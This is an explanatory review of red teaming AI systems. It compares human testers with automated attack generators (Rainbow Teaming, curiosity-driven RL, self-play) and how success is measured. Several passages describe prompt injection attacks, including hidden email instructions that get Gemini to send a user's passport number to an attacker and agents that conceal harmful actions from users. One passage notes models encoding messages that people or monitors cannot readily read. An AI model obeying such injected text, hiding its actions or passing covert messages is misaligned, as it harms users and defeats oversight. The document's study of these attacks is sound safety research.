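# Combining human testers and automated test generation to find unsafe behaviour in AI systems

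## What are human and automated safety testing, and how is success measured?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave unsafely so that its developers can find and fix the faults. The target is the system under attack, which may be a bare model or a finished product. A probe is one input or one whole conversation that testers send to see whether the target fails. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response counts as a failure.

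Human testers range from crowdworkers to scientists and lawyers recruited for their expertise. They write probes, read the target's responses and follow up on whatever looks promising. In automated test generation, a program, now usually another language model, writes the probes and runs them in bulk. Combined testing is any arrangement in which both people and automated test generation influence which failures are found. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reserves the term "red teaming" for human testers, while OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as "using people or AI" to explore a system's risks. The broader definition is more useful for comparing human and automated testing.

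Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The hidden instructions needn't be harmful in themselves. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of text that gets an assistant to urge its user to exercise daily. That is decent advice, but the user never asked for it, and someone other than the user is now directing the assistant.

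Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for human and automated testing, although researchers had already been paying people to provoke chatbots for a few years. In February, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot to answer. A classifier trained to spot offensive text flagged the replies to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. In September, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers, who held short conversations with an AI assistant and scored their own success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers reported success about 35% of the time. The two rates aren't comparable, because the targets were different, the crowdworkers scored their own attacks, and a conversation gives a model more chances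 to fail than a single question does. Ganguli and colleagues planned a proper comparison for later work.

### One test from start to finish

NIST ran a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). One scenario, "TV Spoilers", used plot twists from a television series as a harmless stand-in for dangerous or private information. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) requires the application to tell the user anything about the series up to a cut-off episode and to withhold everything after it, "regardless of direct or indirect user requests". An application can therefore fail by revealing later events or by refusing to discuss earlier ones.

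Suppose the series is *Friends* and the cut-off is season 4, episode 22. The tester gives the target the cut-off and asks who Chandler's love interests are, a question from NIST's list. A full answer would include Monica, whose romance with Chandler begins in that season's finale. If the target mentions the romance, it has leaked information from after the cut-off, but if it lists only the earlier girlfriends, it has followed the rule, and a determined tester will try a less direct question. When the session ended, NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Trained assessors made the final decision on which attacks had succeeded by reading the conversations and applying the two rules.

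A program can run the same test. One language model writes the roundabout questions, the target model answers them, and another model checks each answer for anything that happens after episode 22. The procedure differs only in who writes the questions and judges the answers, and in how often they can do so.

### Issues, examples and attacks

OpenAI's article distinguishes three things that "finding a failure" can mean. An issue is a type of bad behaviour, such as giving illicit advice. An example is a concrete case of the issue, such as explaining how to steal a car. An attack is the input that gets the target to do it. In the television test, leaking protected information is the issue, giving away Chandler and Monica is an example, and the question that draws it out is the attack.

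People and programs may contribute at different levels. In OpenAI's account, people help to identify new issues, new categories of attack and individual examples, while automation helps to brainstorm examples and to generate examples and attacks at larger scale. That leaves the discovery of new issues mostly to people. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes some cases that fit this division. Red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature uncovered a new issue, in which the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. With the image generator DALL-E, human testers found a new category of attack for a familiar issue, sexually explicit pictures. With DALL-E 3, open-ended human testing first exposed gaps, and GPT-4 then wrote many more prompts based on the ones people had supplied.

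These are a company's descriptions of its own practice, chosen to illustrate a point, and they don't include counts of the issues each method found or missed. They show that people can find new issues, but not that programs can't.

Beutel and colleagues automated the lower levels one at a time. They had a language model write a long list of varied goals, which correspond to OpenAI's examples, and then trained a second model to produce attacks for each goal. They split the work this way because a program rewarded only for success tends to find one attack that works and repeat it. They also took goals from an existing collection of attacks written by people. A program's attacks can therefore include human ideas at the example level even when no person worked on the wording.

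### Three ways to count

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, which is successful attempts divided by all attempts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported this rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

A success rate means little unless we know what counts as an attempt. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, divide the number of failing responses by the number of probes. Ganguli and colleagues collected one success score per conversation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that jailbreak studies commonly count goals. Such a study may try one harmful request dozens of times in different ways and record a single success if any of the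 tries worked. The rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues got rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical sets of responses by changing only the judge.

The number of distinct failures is the number of different faults found, counting repeats of the same fault once. This is closer to what a developer needs, since one repair may fix a thousand repeats. However, it is difficult to decide what makes two faults the same. A hundred rewordings of one question about Chandler are a hundred attacks but only one example and one issue, so researchers have to state whether they are counting attacks, examples or issues.

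Coverage is how much of the range of risks, tactics and situations the tests have reached. Unlike the other two measures, it counts areas where the target was tested and didn't fail, because a developer also wants to know where a lack of failures is evidence of safety. Measuring coverage requires a list of what to test, and nobody has a complete one, so a coverage figure only applies to the list used. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". When they had reviewers sort attacks under 20 topic tags, the tag "Other" was common. They also saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though their models had been trained partly on computer code.

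Success rate and the number of distinct faults found can rank testers in opposite orders. Suppose Tester A succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, always with the same fault, while Tester B succeeds in 6 of 100, each time with a different fault.

| Measure | Tester A | Tester B | Who found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, per attempt | 30% | 6% | A |
| Distinct failures | 1 | 6 | B |
| Coverage | unknown | unknown | cannot tell |

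Coverage stays unknown because successes alone don't show which risks the other attempts tested. On a checklist of ten risks, Tester A's 30 successes could come from testing only one risk (10% coverage), or from testing all ten and finding unsafe behaviour in only one (100% coverage). Tester B's six faults might all fall under the same risk.

Both human and automated testers can end up like Tester A, repeating one pattern that works. Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible". Some crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study, who were paid by the task, filled in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

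### What more attempts do to the result

A target that resists a request once may not resist it every time, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

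1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 2% this grows quickly:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 8 | about 15% |
| 35 | about 51% |
| 100 | about 87% |
| 472 | over 99.9% |

Suppose a person has time for 8 attempts to make an AI system comply with an unsafe request, a program makes 472, and every attempt is equally likely to succeed. The person will most likely fail, and the program will almost certainly succeed at least once. A reader who sees only whether each of them succeeded will conclude that the program is far more skilled.

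Something like this has happened in print. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that credited one automated jailbreak method with 89% success and an older method with 31%. The winner had 392 responses per request from which to pick its best, and the loser had one. At a p of only 1%, 392 independent attempts would already succeed 98% of the time. In an experiment of their own they took a model that had given way to 31% of a set of undisguised requests when asked once, and simply asked up to 50 times. The rate went to 83%, with no jailbreak at all. (Many of the requests were mild enough that answering them broke no sensible policy, so the 83% says more about repetition than about danger.)

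The formula is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because real attempts are not independent. One reason is that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose fifty requests have an average success chance of 2%. If each has a 2% chance, 472 attempts at each will break practically all fifty. If one always works and the other forty-nine never do, the average is still 2%, but 472 attempts at each will break only one. Published figures can be ambiguous in the same way. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. Independent attempts with a chance of just under 7% each would produce that figure, but so would a mixture in which half the cases succeed on the first attempt and the other half never do. An eleventh attempt would be useful only if the first explanation were correct.

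Testers also learn from earlier attempts, so their chance of success can rise as testing goes on. A person who gets a refusal tries a different approach, and some programs do too. Beutel and colleagues, for example, show their attacker its earlier attempts and reward it for departing from them. Lazy repetition has the opposite effect, since a near-copy of a failed probe will probably fail for the same reason. Within a conversation, the target's earlier replies also affect its later ones, and Perez and colleagues found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely. NIST dealt with part of the problem by requiring that every application could return to the same starting state between sessions. This stops the target from carrying anything over but doesn't affect what the tester remembers.

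### More than what?

Whether people and programs together find more failures depends on whether they are compared with people alone, automation alone, or the better of the two. A study that settles one of these comparisons may not settle the others. Suppose that, on the same budget, people alone find 10 distinct failures, a program alone finds 40, and a combination finds 25. The combination finds more than people alone, but a developer who adopted it for that reason would find 15 fewer failures than with the program alone.

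If people alone find H distinct failures, automation alone finds A, and combined testing finds C, all on the same target with the same resources, then combined testing should be judged by the more demanding standard of whether C is larger than both H and A.

The condition about resources matters because anyone can run both methods separately and pool the results, and the pool can never hold fewer distinct failures than the better method found. Testers A and B would have six between them if A's fault is among B's, and seven if it isn't. But they would have used 200 attempts, and B alone might have found seven or more with the same 200. The pooled success rate would be 36 out of 200, or 18%, well below A's 30% even if the pair found more faults than either tester did, so the attack success rate alone isn't enough to answer the question.

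It is also unclear what "the same resources" should mean. A program's attempts cost less than a person's, so equal numbers of attempts favour people, while equal spending may favour the program. "Automation alone" also rarely excludes human work. Beutel and colleagues drew some of their goals from human attacks, and Perez and colleagues trained their judge on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. A comparison with such a system therefore measures the value of adding more human effort to what is already built in.

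## How do programs generate safety tests, and what do they miss?

A program that makes a target fail often is fairly easy to build, but one that makes it fail in many different ways is much harder. The question generator that Perez and colleagues trained did not achieve this variety, and most of its questions contained the word "invisible". Researchers have since developed several kinds of generator that aim to find more varied failures. Some rewrite existing prompts and keep the best results in a varied archive. Others have an attacker model read each reply and try again, train the attacker by rewarding it for success, or train the attacker and the target together. Working systems often combine these methods.

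### Rewriting prompts and keeping a varied archive

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) addresses repetition by sorting attacks into a grid. The rows are ten kinds of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the columns are ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt the program has found so far for that combination.

In the television test, the rows might be kinds of spoiler (romances, deaths, new jobs) and the columns the same styles of attack. One round would go like this:

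1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, say a role-play question about romances. It also picks a different cell to improve, say misspelled questions about deaths, and it favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the question twice, once to change the topic and once to change the style.
3. The program throws the new question away if it is too similar to the old one.
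4. The target answers the new question.
5. A judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. Whichever prompt drew the worse answer keeps the place.

Moving prompts between cells is important. Samvelyan and colleagues tried one version that wrote each prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cell, and both did worse. An attack that works for one risk often works for another after a few changes.

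After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3, two of Meta's open models, and 98% did so from two less guarded models. These are percentages of the 100 prompts the program kept, not the 2,000 it tried, so they measure how well it filled its grid rather than the chance that any one attempt will work.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. It scores each prompt separately instead of comparing prompts in pairs, and keeps all those above a threshold. Against Ministral 8B, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while the original method, Rainbow Teaming, kept 100. Its headline success rate was 95.55%, against 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, but that result comes from one model and one set of starting prompts, and counts only the best prompt in each cell. With all the prompts included, the rate was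 87.39%. Rainbow Teaming also did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments, which used a far larger model to rewrite the prompts and ran twice as many rounds. It is therefore hard to say how much of *RainbowPlus*'s advantage comes from its bigger archive.

The choice of target model made an even larger difference. In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues started from 400 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any rewriting of it worked. RainbowPlus succeeded on more than 90% of the requests with most of the small open models, but on 29% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 6% with GPT-4.1 Nano. An older method that first takes time to build a stock of strategies reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. High success rates in this literature often come from tests on small models with weak safety training.

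### Reading each reply and trying again

A second family of methods works on one goal at a time, much as a person would. An attacker model writes a probe, gets back the target's reply or a score, and uses that feedback to write a better probe. Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models this way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that can read and send email. The user asks for a summary of the latest message, which contains hidden instructions to send the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

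Google's testers found the first successful attacks by hand. They turned to automation because Gemini's replies varied from one run to the next and new versions of the model arrived faster than people could retest them. They built several attack generators. One pairs an attacker model with a critic model that suggests improvements. Another builds a tree of attempts and prunes the weak branches. A third searches for strings of meaningless characters that make an attack more likely to succeed.

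An attacker doesn't know what a stranger's conversation will contain, so each attack had to work on conversations that weren't used to generate it. The attack success rate is the share of 500 of these test conversations in which a method's best attack extracted the private information. A program can check whether Gemini sent the passport number to the attacker's address, so nobody has to judge how harmful a reply is. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one method passed 70% in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce.

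Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks of this kind, using examples from the same generators, and tested it in two ways. When the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. When they let the generators develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the results were much less reassuring:

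| Where the instructions were hidden | Generator | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Branching tree | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Attacker and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Meaningless strings | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | Branching tree | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Attacker and critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Meaningless strings | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% is an average over many old attacks, while each figure in the table is for the best new attack of its kind, so we should expect some difference. Still, as Shi and colleagues say, they would have thought the model much safer than it was if they had only replayed their old attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama 2 on 1,200 prompts from their own archives. The success rate on 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained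 model reached 39%.

Attacks developed with a defence in place aren't always better than attacks developed on the undefended model, though, so a careful tester has to run both. Shi and colleagues tested eight added defences against three generators. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the attacks developed on the undefended model worked better, perhaps because the defence gave the generator misleading feedback while remaining easy to break.

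The tests cover a narrow range of situations. The attacker needs Gemini to take only one extra action, nearly everything is text, and Google used the same generators for training and testing. The tests also leave out the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products. Such safeguards can matter a lot. In the calendar scenario, adding one warning to the model's instructions cut the highest attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%.

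### Rewarding the attacker

Unlike the methods so far, reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker writes a probe, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring probes more likely.

If the score depends only on success, training leads the attacker to repeat itself. Suppose an attacker can produce ten attacks, each exploiting a different fault. Attack A works 90% of the time and each of the other nine works 60% of the time. Using all ten equally would succeed 63 times in 100 attempts, while using only A would succeed 90 times, so training favours using only A.

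Training can get there quickly. Suppose that each round multiplies the chance of choosing an attack by that attack's success rate, and then rescales the chances so that they add up to 100%. Attack A gains on each of its rivals by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 every round:

| Rounds of training | Chance that the attacker chooses A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

Real training is more complicated than this, but it tends towards the same result. The score doesn't reward trying anything new, so an attack that is slightly better at the start displaces nine others that also work.

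Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, add a bonus for novelty. In simple form, the reward becomes

reward = success + weight × novelty.

A probe is novel if its wording and meaning overlap little with earlier probes. (The full formula also has terms that keep the probes readable and the attacker's choices somewhat random.) To see what the weight does, say that an attack has a novelty of 1 the first time, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third time. The average reward for each choice is then:

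| Probe | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, first use | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| Attack A, second use | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| Attack A, third use | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Another working attack, first use | 0.60 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
| A new probe that never works | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With a weight of 0, the best choice is always A. With a weight of 0.5, it is best to use A twice and then switch to another attack, because 1.10 is higher than 1.07. With a weight of 2, a new probe that never works scores higher than a second use of A, so an attacker can score well just by trying something different. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs tuning and that the right value may depend on the model and the task.

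Their attacker had only 137 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The novelty bonus increased its success rate as well as the variety of its attacks against two models that follow instructions, presumably because an attacker that explores more also finds better attacks. The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies classed as toxic from Llama 2, which had produced no toxic replies in an earlier published test.

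Beutel and colleagues changed the reward further. They gave the attacker a specific goal and an example attack each time, and multiplied the parts of the reward together:

reward = success × closeness to the example × difference in style from earlier attempts × a factor that favours short attacks.

Multiplying the parts of the reward makes it harder for the attacker to score well overall while neglecting one of them. A successful copy of an earlier attack would score 1 + 0 = 1 if the reward added success to difference in style, but scores 1 × 0 = 0 when it multiplies them. Closeness to the example counts only on the first attempt at a goal, and difference in style only on later ones. The measure of style excludes the subject of the attack as far as possible. Requests for a poem about theft and a poem about fraud use the same trick, so the attacker should get little credit for switching between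 them.

Beutel and colleagues tested these attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attempts at each of 654 goals. The success rates below are averages over all attempts. A diversity of 0 means the attacks are all alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, just an instruction and an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
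| Hong and colleagues' novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate is 17 points lower, but its tests are about ten times as varied in style. The comparison with the novelty bonus is less certain because that method's success rate varied greatly between its three training runs.

A more serious problem with the 79% is that it counts any reply that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged, whether or not the attacker achieved its assigned goal. Only about 3% of the full method's attacks achieved their goal, compared with 15% for a simpler version that didn't train the attacker over a series of attempts. The attacker mostly learned to get replies flagged regardless of the goal, so a long and varied list of goals didn't produce an equally varied set of failures. The method did better on prompt injection, where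 an attack succeeded only if it achieved its assigned goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% without training.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

If the target never changes, an attacker can keep succeeding with the same attack. In self-play, the target learns to resist the attacks just found, so the attacker has to find new ones.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single language model plays both attacker and defender. In each round, the attacker gets a harmful or harmless starting prompt and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A judge model then decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker scores if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a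 harmless request, and the defender gets the opposite score. Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender trained this way would be safe against every possible prompt if the game reached an equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Suppose an unsafe answer scores below zero and a refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium it can't average less than zero. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below zero, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge model, and Liu and colleagues accept that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, which theirs clearly didn't. For the largest model they trained, the success rate of a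 standard set of disguised harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, while that of an attack program that plans whole conversations fell only from 76% to 66%.

Self-play made the attacks much more varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how unevenly an attacker uses them, rose from 1.9 to 4.6, still a small part of the list.

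However, training against a changing defender isn't enough by itself to produce varied attacks. In the main version of Liu and colleagues' method, each role reasons privately before writing. Without that step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all the methods they compared, including training against a fixed defender. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI has since used self-play to train its own attacker model, GPT-Red, against a range of defenders.

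### Many prompts, fewer failures

Recent work has reduced repetition more than any other weakness of automated testing. The size of the reduction is harder to judge because most studies measure how different the prompts look rather than how many distinct failures they expose.

RainbowPlus sorts its 10,418 prompts into a grid of risks and styles, but the many prompts in one cell may largely repeat one failure. Dang and colleagues measure diversity by how many individual words the prompts share. They calculated this only for a version with one prompt per cell, because the calculation takes too long on the whole collection. That version scored 0.84, the same as Rainbow Teaming. It is unknown whether the extra prompts in the full collection reveal many more kinds of failure.

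Measures like this can also be misleading. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks generated with the novelty bonus scored fairly well for diversity but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". They included the factor for short attacks because an attacker could make its prompts look different by adding arbitrary text. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which presents another reinforcement learning method, reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks encourage diversity less and less as training continues.

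Making prompts more varied usually lowers their success rate, so it is tempting to give up variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the step that discards near-copies, Rainbow Teaming's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of the overlap between prompts nearly doubled. Without that step, the program put the same few effective prompts in many different cells.

One experiment in Rainbow Teaming comes closer to counting distinct failures. The method generated ten prompts for each of 100 specific harmful requests. According to one automated judge, 66 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded, covering 41 different requests. An attacker that reads replies and tries again, using the same language model and twice as many prompts, covered 11. Under a stricter judge, Rainbow Teaming covered only 7 requests and the other attacker covered 1. Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges, but both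 of its results are far below the 92% it achieves when any unsafe answer in a broad category counts.

### The list that people supply

All these generators start from something people chose. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed their ten risks and ten styles in advance, so even a full grid provides no information about risks outside those ten. Dang and colleagues list the need to define categories by hand as a limitation of their own method. Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrites prompts from an existing collection, and gets a lower reward if it changes a harmful prompt into a harmless one or the reverse.

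Google's results show how an omission from the tests could hide a weakness. The team included email attacks in Gemini 2.5's training and deliberately left out calendar attacks to see whether the resistance would carry over. It hardly did against the strongest generator, whose attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time for calendar events and 53.6% for email. If nobody had put calendar events on the list of things to test, the email result would have been the worst on record.

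OpenAI says that its internal automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injection against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent, and that this led to a security update. This is a company's account of its own work, but it suggests that programs, as well as people, can discover new classes of attack. OpenAI was already concerned about prompt injection, so the program found a new class of attack within a known issue. None of these generators has a step designed to look for new issues.

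### Blind spots that the attacker and the target share

In Samvelyan and colleagues' main experiment, one version of Llama 2 rewrote the prompts and judged the answers, and another version was the target. Models from one family share much of their training. If Llama 2 doesn't recognise a phrase as an insult, it is unlikely to write a prompt to elicit it, the target may use it freely, and the judge probably won't flag it. Self-play could make this worse, because the attacker and the defender are the same model.

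This worry is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. Samvelyan and colleagues found that attacks developed on Llama 2 also succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B and 48% of the time on GPT-4o, so a generator isn't limited to its own family's weaknesses. But the worry is about attacks that Llama 2 failed to generate, which these results don't cover. A better test would run generators built on several model families against one target and compare the distinct failures each found.

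Work from 2025 has partly addressed the judge's side of the problem. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a judge from a different family, then evaluated it with their usual judge, and most of the safety gains remained. Dang and colleagues were less careful, because the final judge they describe as independent is a larger model from the same series as the judge that guided the search. The two could easily make the same mistakes.

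### Strange inputs and unfamiliar harms

Some automated attacks use prompts that no user would type. One of the prompts that Hong and colleagues' attacker found for Llama 2 asks about the most important thing "you've ever done in the life of a Chinese cook". Llama 2 replied that the question made no sense and that a Chinese cook doesn't have a personal life. The classifier gave this reply an 88% chance of being toxic. The reply is odd and slightly rude, but few developers would want to spend much time on it. A count of 196 successes means less if many of them are like this.

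How much realism matters depends on who might send the input. A strange question is poor evidence of what ordinary users will come across. But someone attacking an email assistant doesn't care whether the hidden instructions read naturally, so meaningless strings are a fair test of that kind of attack. They also seem easier to defend against, and the strongest generators of 2025 could succeed without them. Training reduced the success rate of Google's string-based attacks to 4.2% or less, while attacks in ordinary language still succeeded at rates between 40.8% and 94.6%.

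Self-play may have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues report that attacks from self-play were much less likely under the original model than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and they take this as a sign of new strategies. But unnatural text would also be unlikely under that model, so the measure can't distinguish it from new strategies.

The evidence on local and specialist harms is thinner. Srivastava and colleagues describe JailBench, a Chinese-language test set that exposed serious weaknesses that English-centred test sets had missed. They also point out that a success rate can mislead if the probes don't suit the product. A bank's chatbot might resist every jailbreak in a standard general collection and still give a customer dangerous financial advice. Samvelyan and colleagues found limits in general-purpose models when they applied Rainbow Teaming to cybersecurity.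 The automated judge counted all the prompts as successful, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

A program might still be able to test for such harms if it had the right list of risks and a competent judge. The JailBench result concerns what English-centred test sets leave out, and a generator that started from a Chinese list might do well. But somebody has to know that the list is needed, and the experiments of 2025 did little to find out whether a program could work that out for itself. Liu and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Google's team all relied on general categories of harm or on a few common office tasks.

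## What do human testers find, and what limits them?

The usual argument for human testers is that their intuition takes them beyond the lists of risks and requests that automated generators start from. "Intuition" covers several abilities: noticing an odd reply and following it up, knowing a field or a culture, thinking of a new kind of fault to look for, and judging what would matter to a user. There are examples of each, but some are much better documented than others.

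### What intuition means in practice

OpenAI's outside testers noticed, for example, that GPT-4o imitated users' voices. A tester who only read the replies would have missed this, because the transcript would have looked normal. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the data from this testing to build safeguards, along with automated tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voice.

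The same discovery involved a judgement about users. A copied voice could help a fraudster, but Ahmad and colleagues also treat it as an ordinary product fault, because the assistant is supposed to keep the voice it was given. Their testers have also reported products that work less well for some groups of people, which a search for harmful content would not find. It is unclear how much of this judgement came from the testers and how much from the OpenAI staff who read their reports.

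The best example of testers finding a new kind of fault to look for comes from GPT-4. They found that the model could encode and decode text in formats that people can't read at a glance. OpenAI then began to test whether one model could compress or encrypt a message so that another model could recover it.

There is less evidence on specialist knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues mention scientists who assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments, but they don't describe a fault that only a scientist would have spotted.

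Testers' use of cultural knowledge is better documented. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces prejudice in hiring and dating. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area only wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and wrote a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor. Others used job interviews, family meals and blind dates. The participants judged 52 of their 82 conversations successful.

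It's hard to say how much of this outsiders could have done, because the study had no comparison group of outsiders and the researchers told the participants which prejudice to look for. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That suggests they recognise harm that others overlook, but it doesn't show that they are better at provoking it.

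### Paid crowds

Ganguli and colleagues collected an early large dataset of attacks by paid crowdworkers. Each crowdworker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then talked to an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the crowdworker picked the more harmful one. This gave the crowdworker twice as many chances to catch a bad reply, and gave the researchers data for training safer models. The crowdworkers attacked twelve models (four versions of an assistant, each in three sizes), but 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks (46%) targeted just one of them.

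In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Attacks on the last subject succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such behaviour is subtler. The full dataset also contained a few unexpected kinds of attack, including a small group in which testers tried to elicit misinformation in roundabout ways and another about cruelty to animals.

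Despite its size, the crowdworkers' dataset lacked a class of role-play attacks that the researchers found while testing the models informally. The researchers had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they acknowledge that more guidance, or more testers with specialist knowledge, might have filled some of the gaps.

### Outside experts

OpenAI relies on guidance much more when it recruits outside experts. Ahmad and colleagues describe its practice as of November 2024. Staff first decide which risks deserve attention, based on early test results and what they expect the new model to be able to do, and then look for people who know those areas. The priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own for GPT-4, and misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3. Staff also consider testers' languages, locations and backgrounds.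 The experts can add to the list of risks once they start work.

OpenAI then has to choose which version of the system to give the experts. They can learn what the system is capable of by testing an early model without safeguards, but the faults they find may be gone by release. Testing the finished product shows what users will face, but if OpenAI waits until after launch to do this, users may run into the faults first.

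The briefing describes the model, its safeguards and the areas that matter most. In exploratory campaigns the experts may test whatever they like, while more structured ones specify the area to test and the kind of attacker to imagine. Experts usually report each finding as a prompt and a reply, or as a whole conversation, and add a category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons are valuable because OpenAI may have no rule that covers the finding.

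### Contests and outside networks

Almost anyone can enter a prize contest, but the organisers decide exactly what counts as a win. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a contest site called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held there in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models across 44 scenarios. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario. Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

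*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that also tested whether attacks could be hidden from the user. In each scenario, an AI agent is partway through a job for a user, such as sorting email or fixing code. The contestant sees the conversation so far, knows which harmful action to bring about, and writes the hidden text that the agent will read next. In most scenarios, the attack counts only if the agent takes the action and its final reply to the user gives no sign of it. Real attackers usually know much less about the conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

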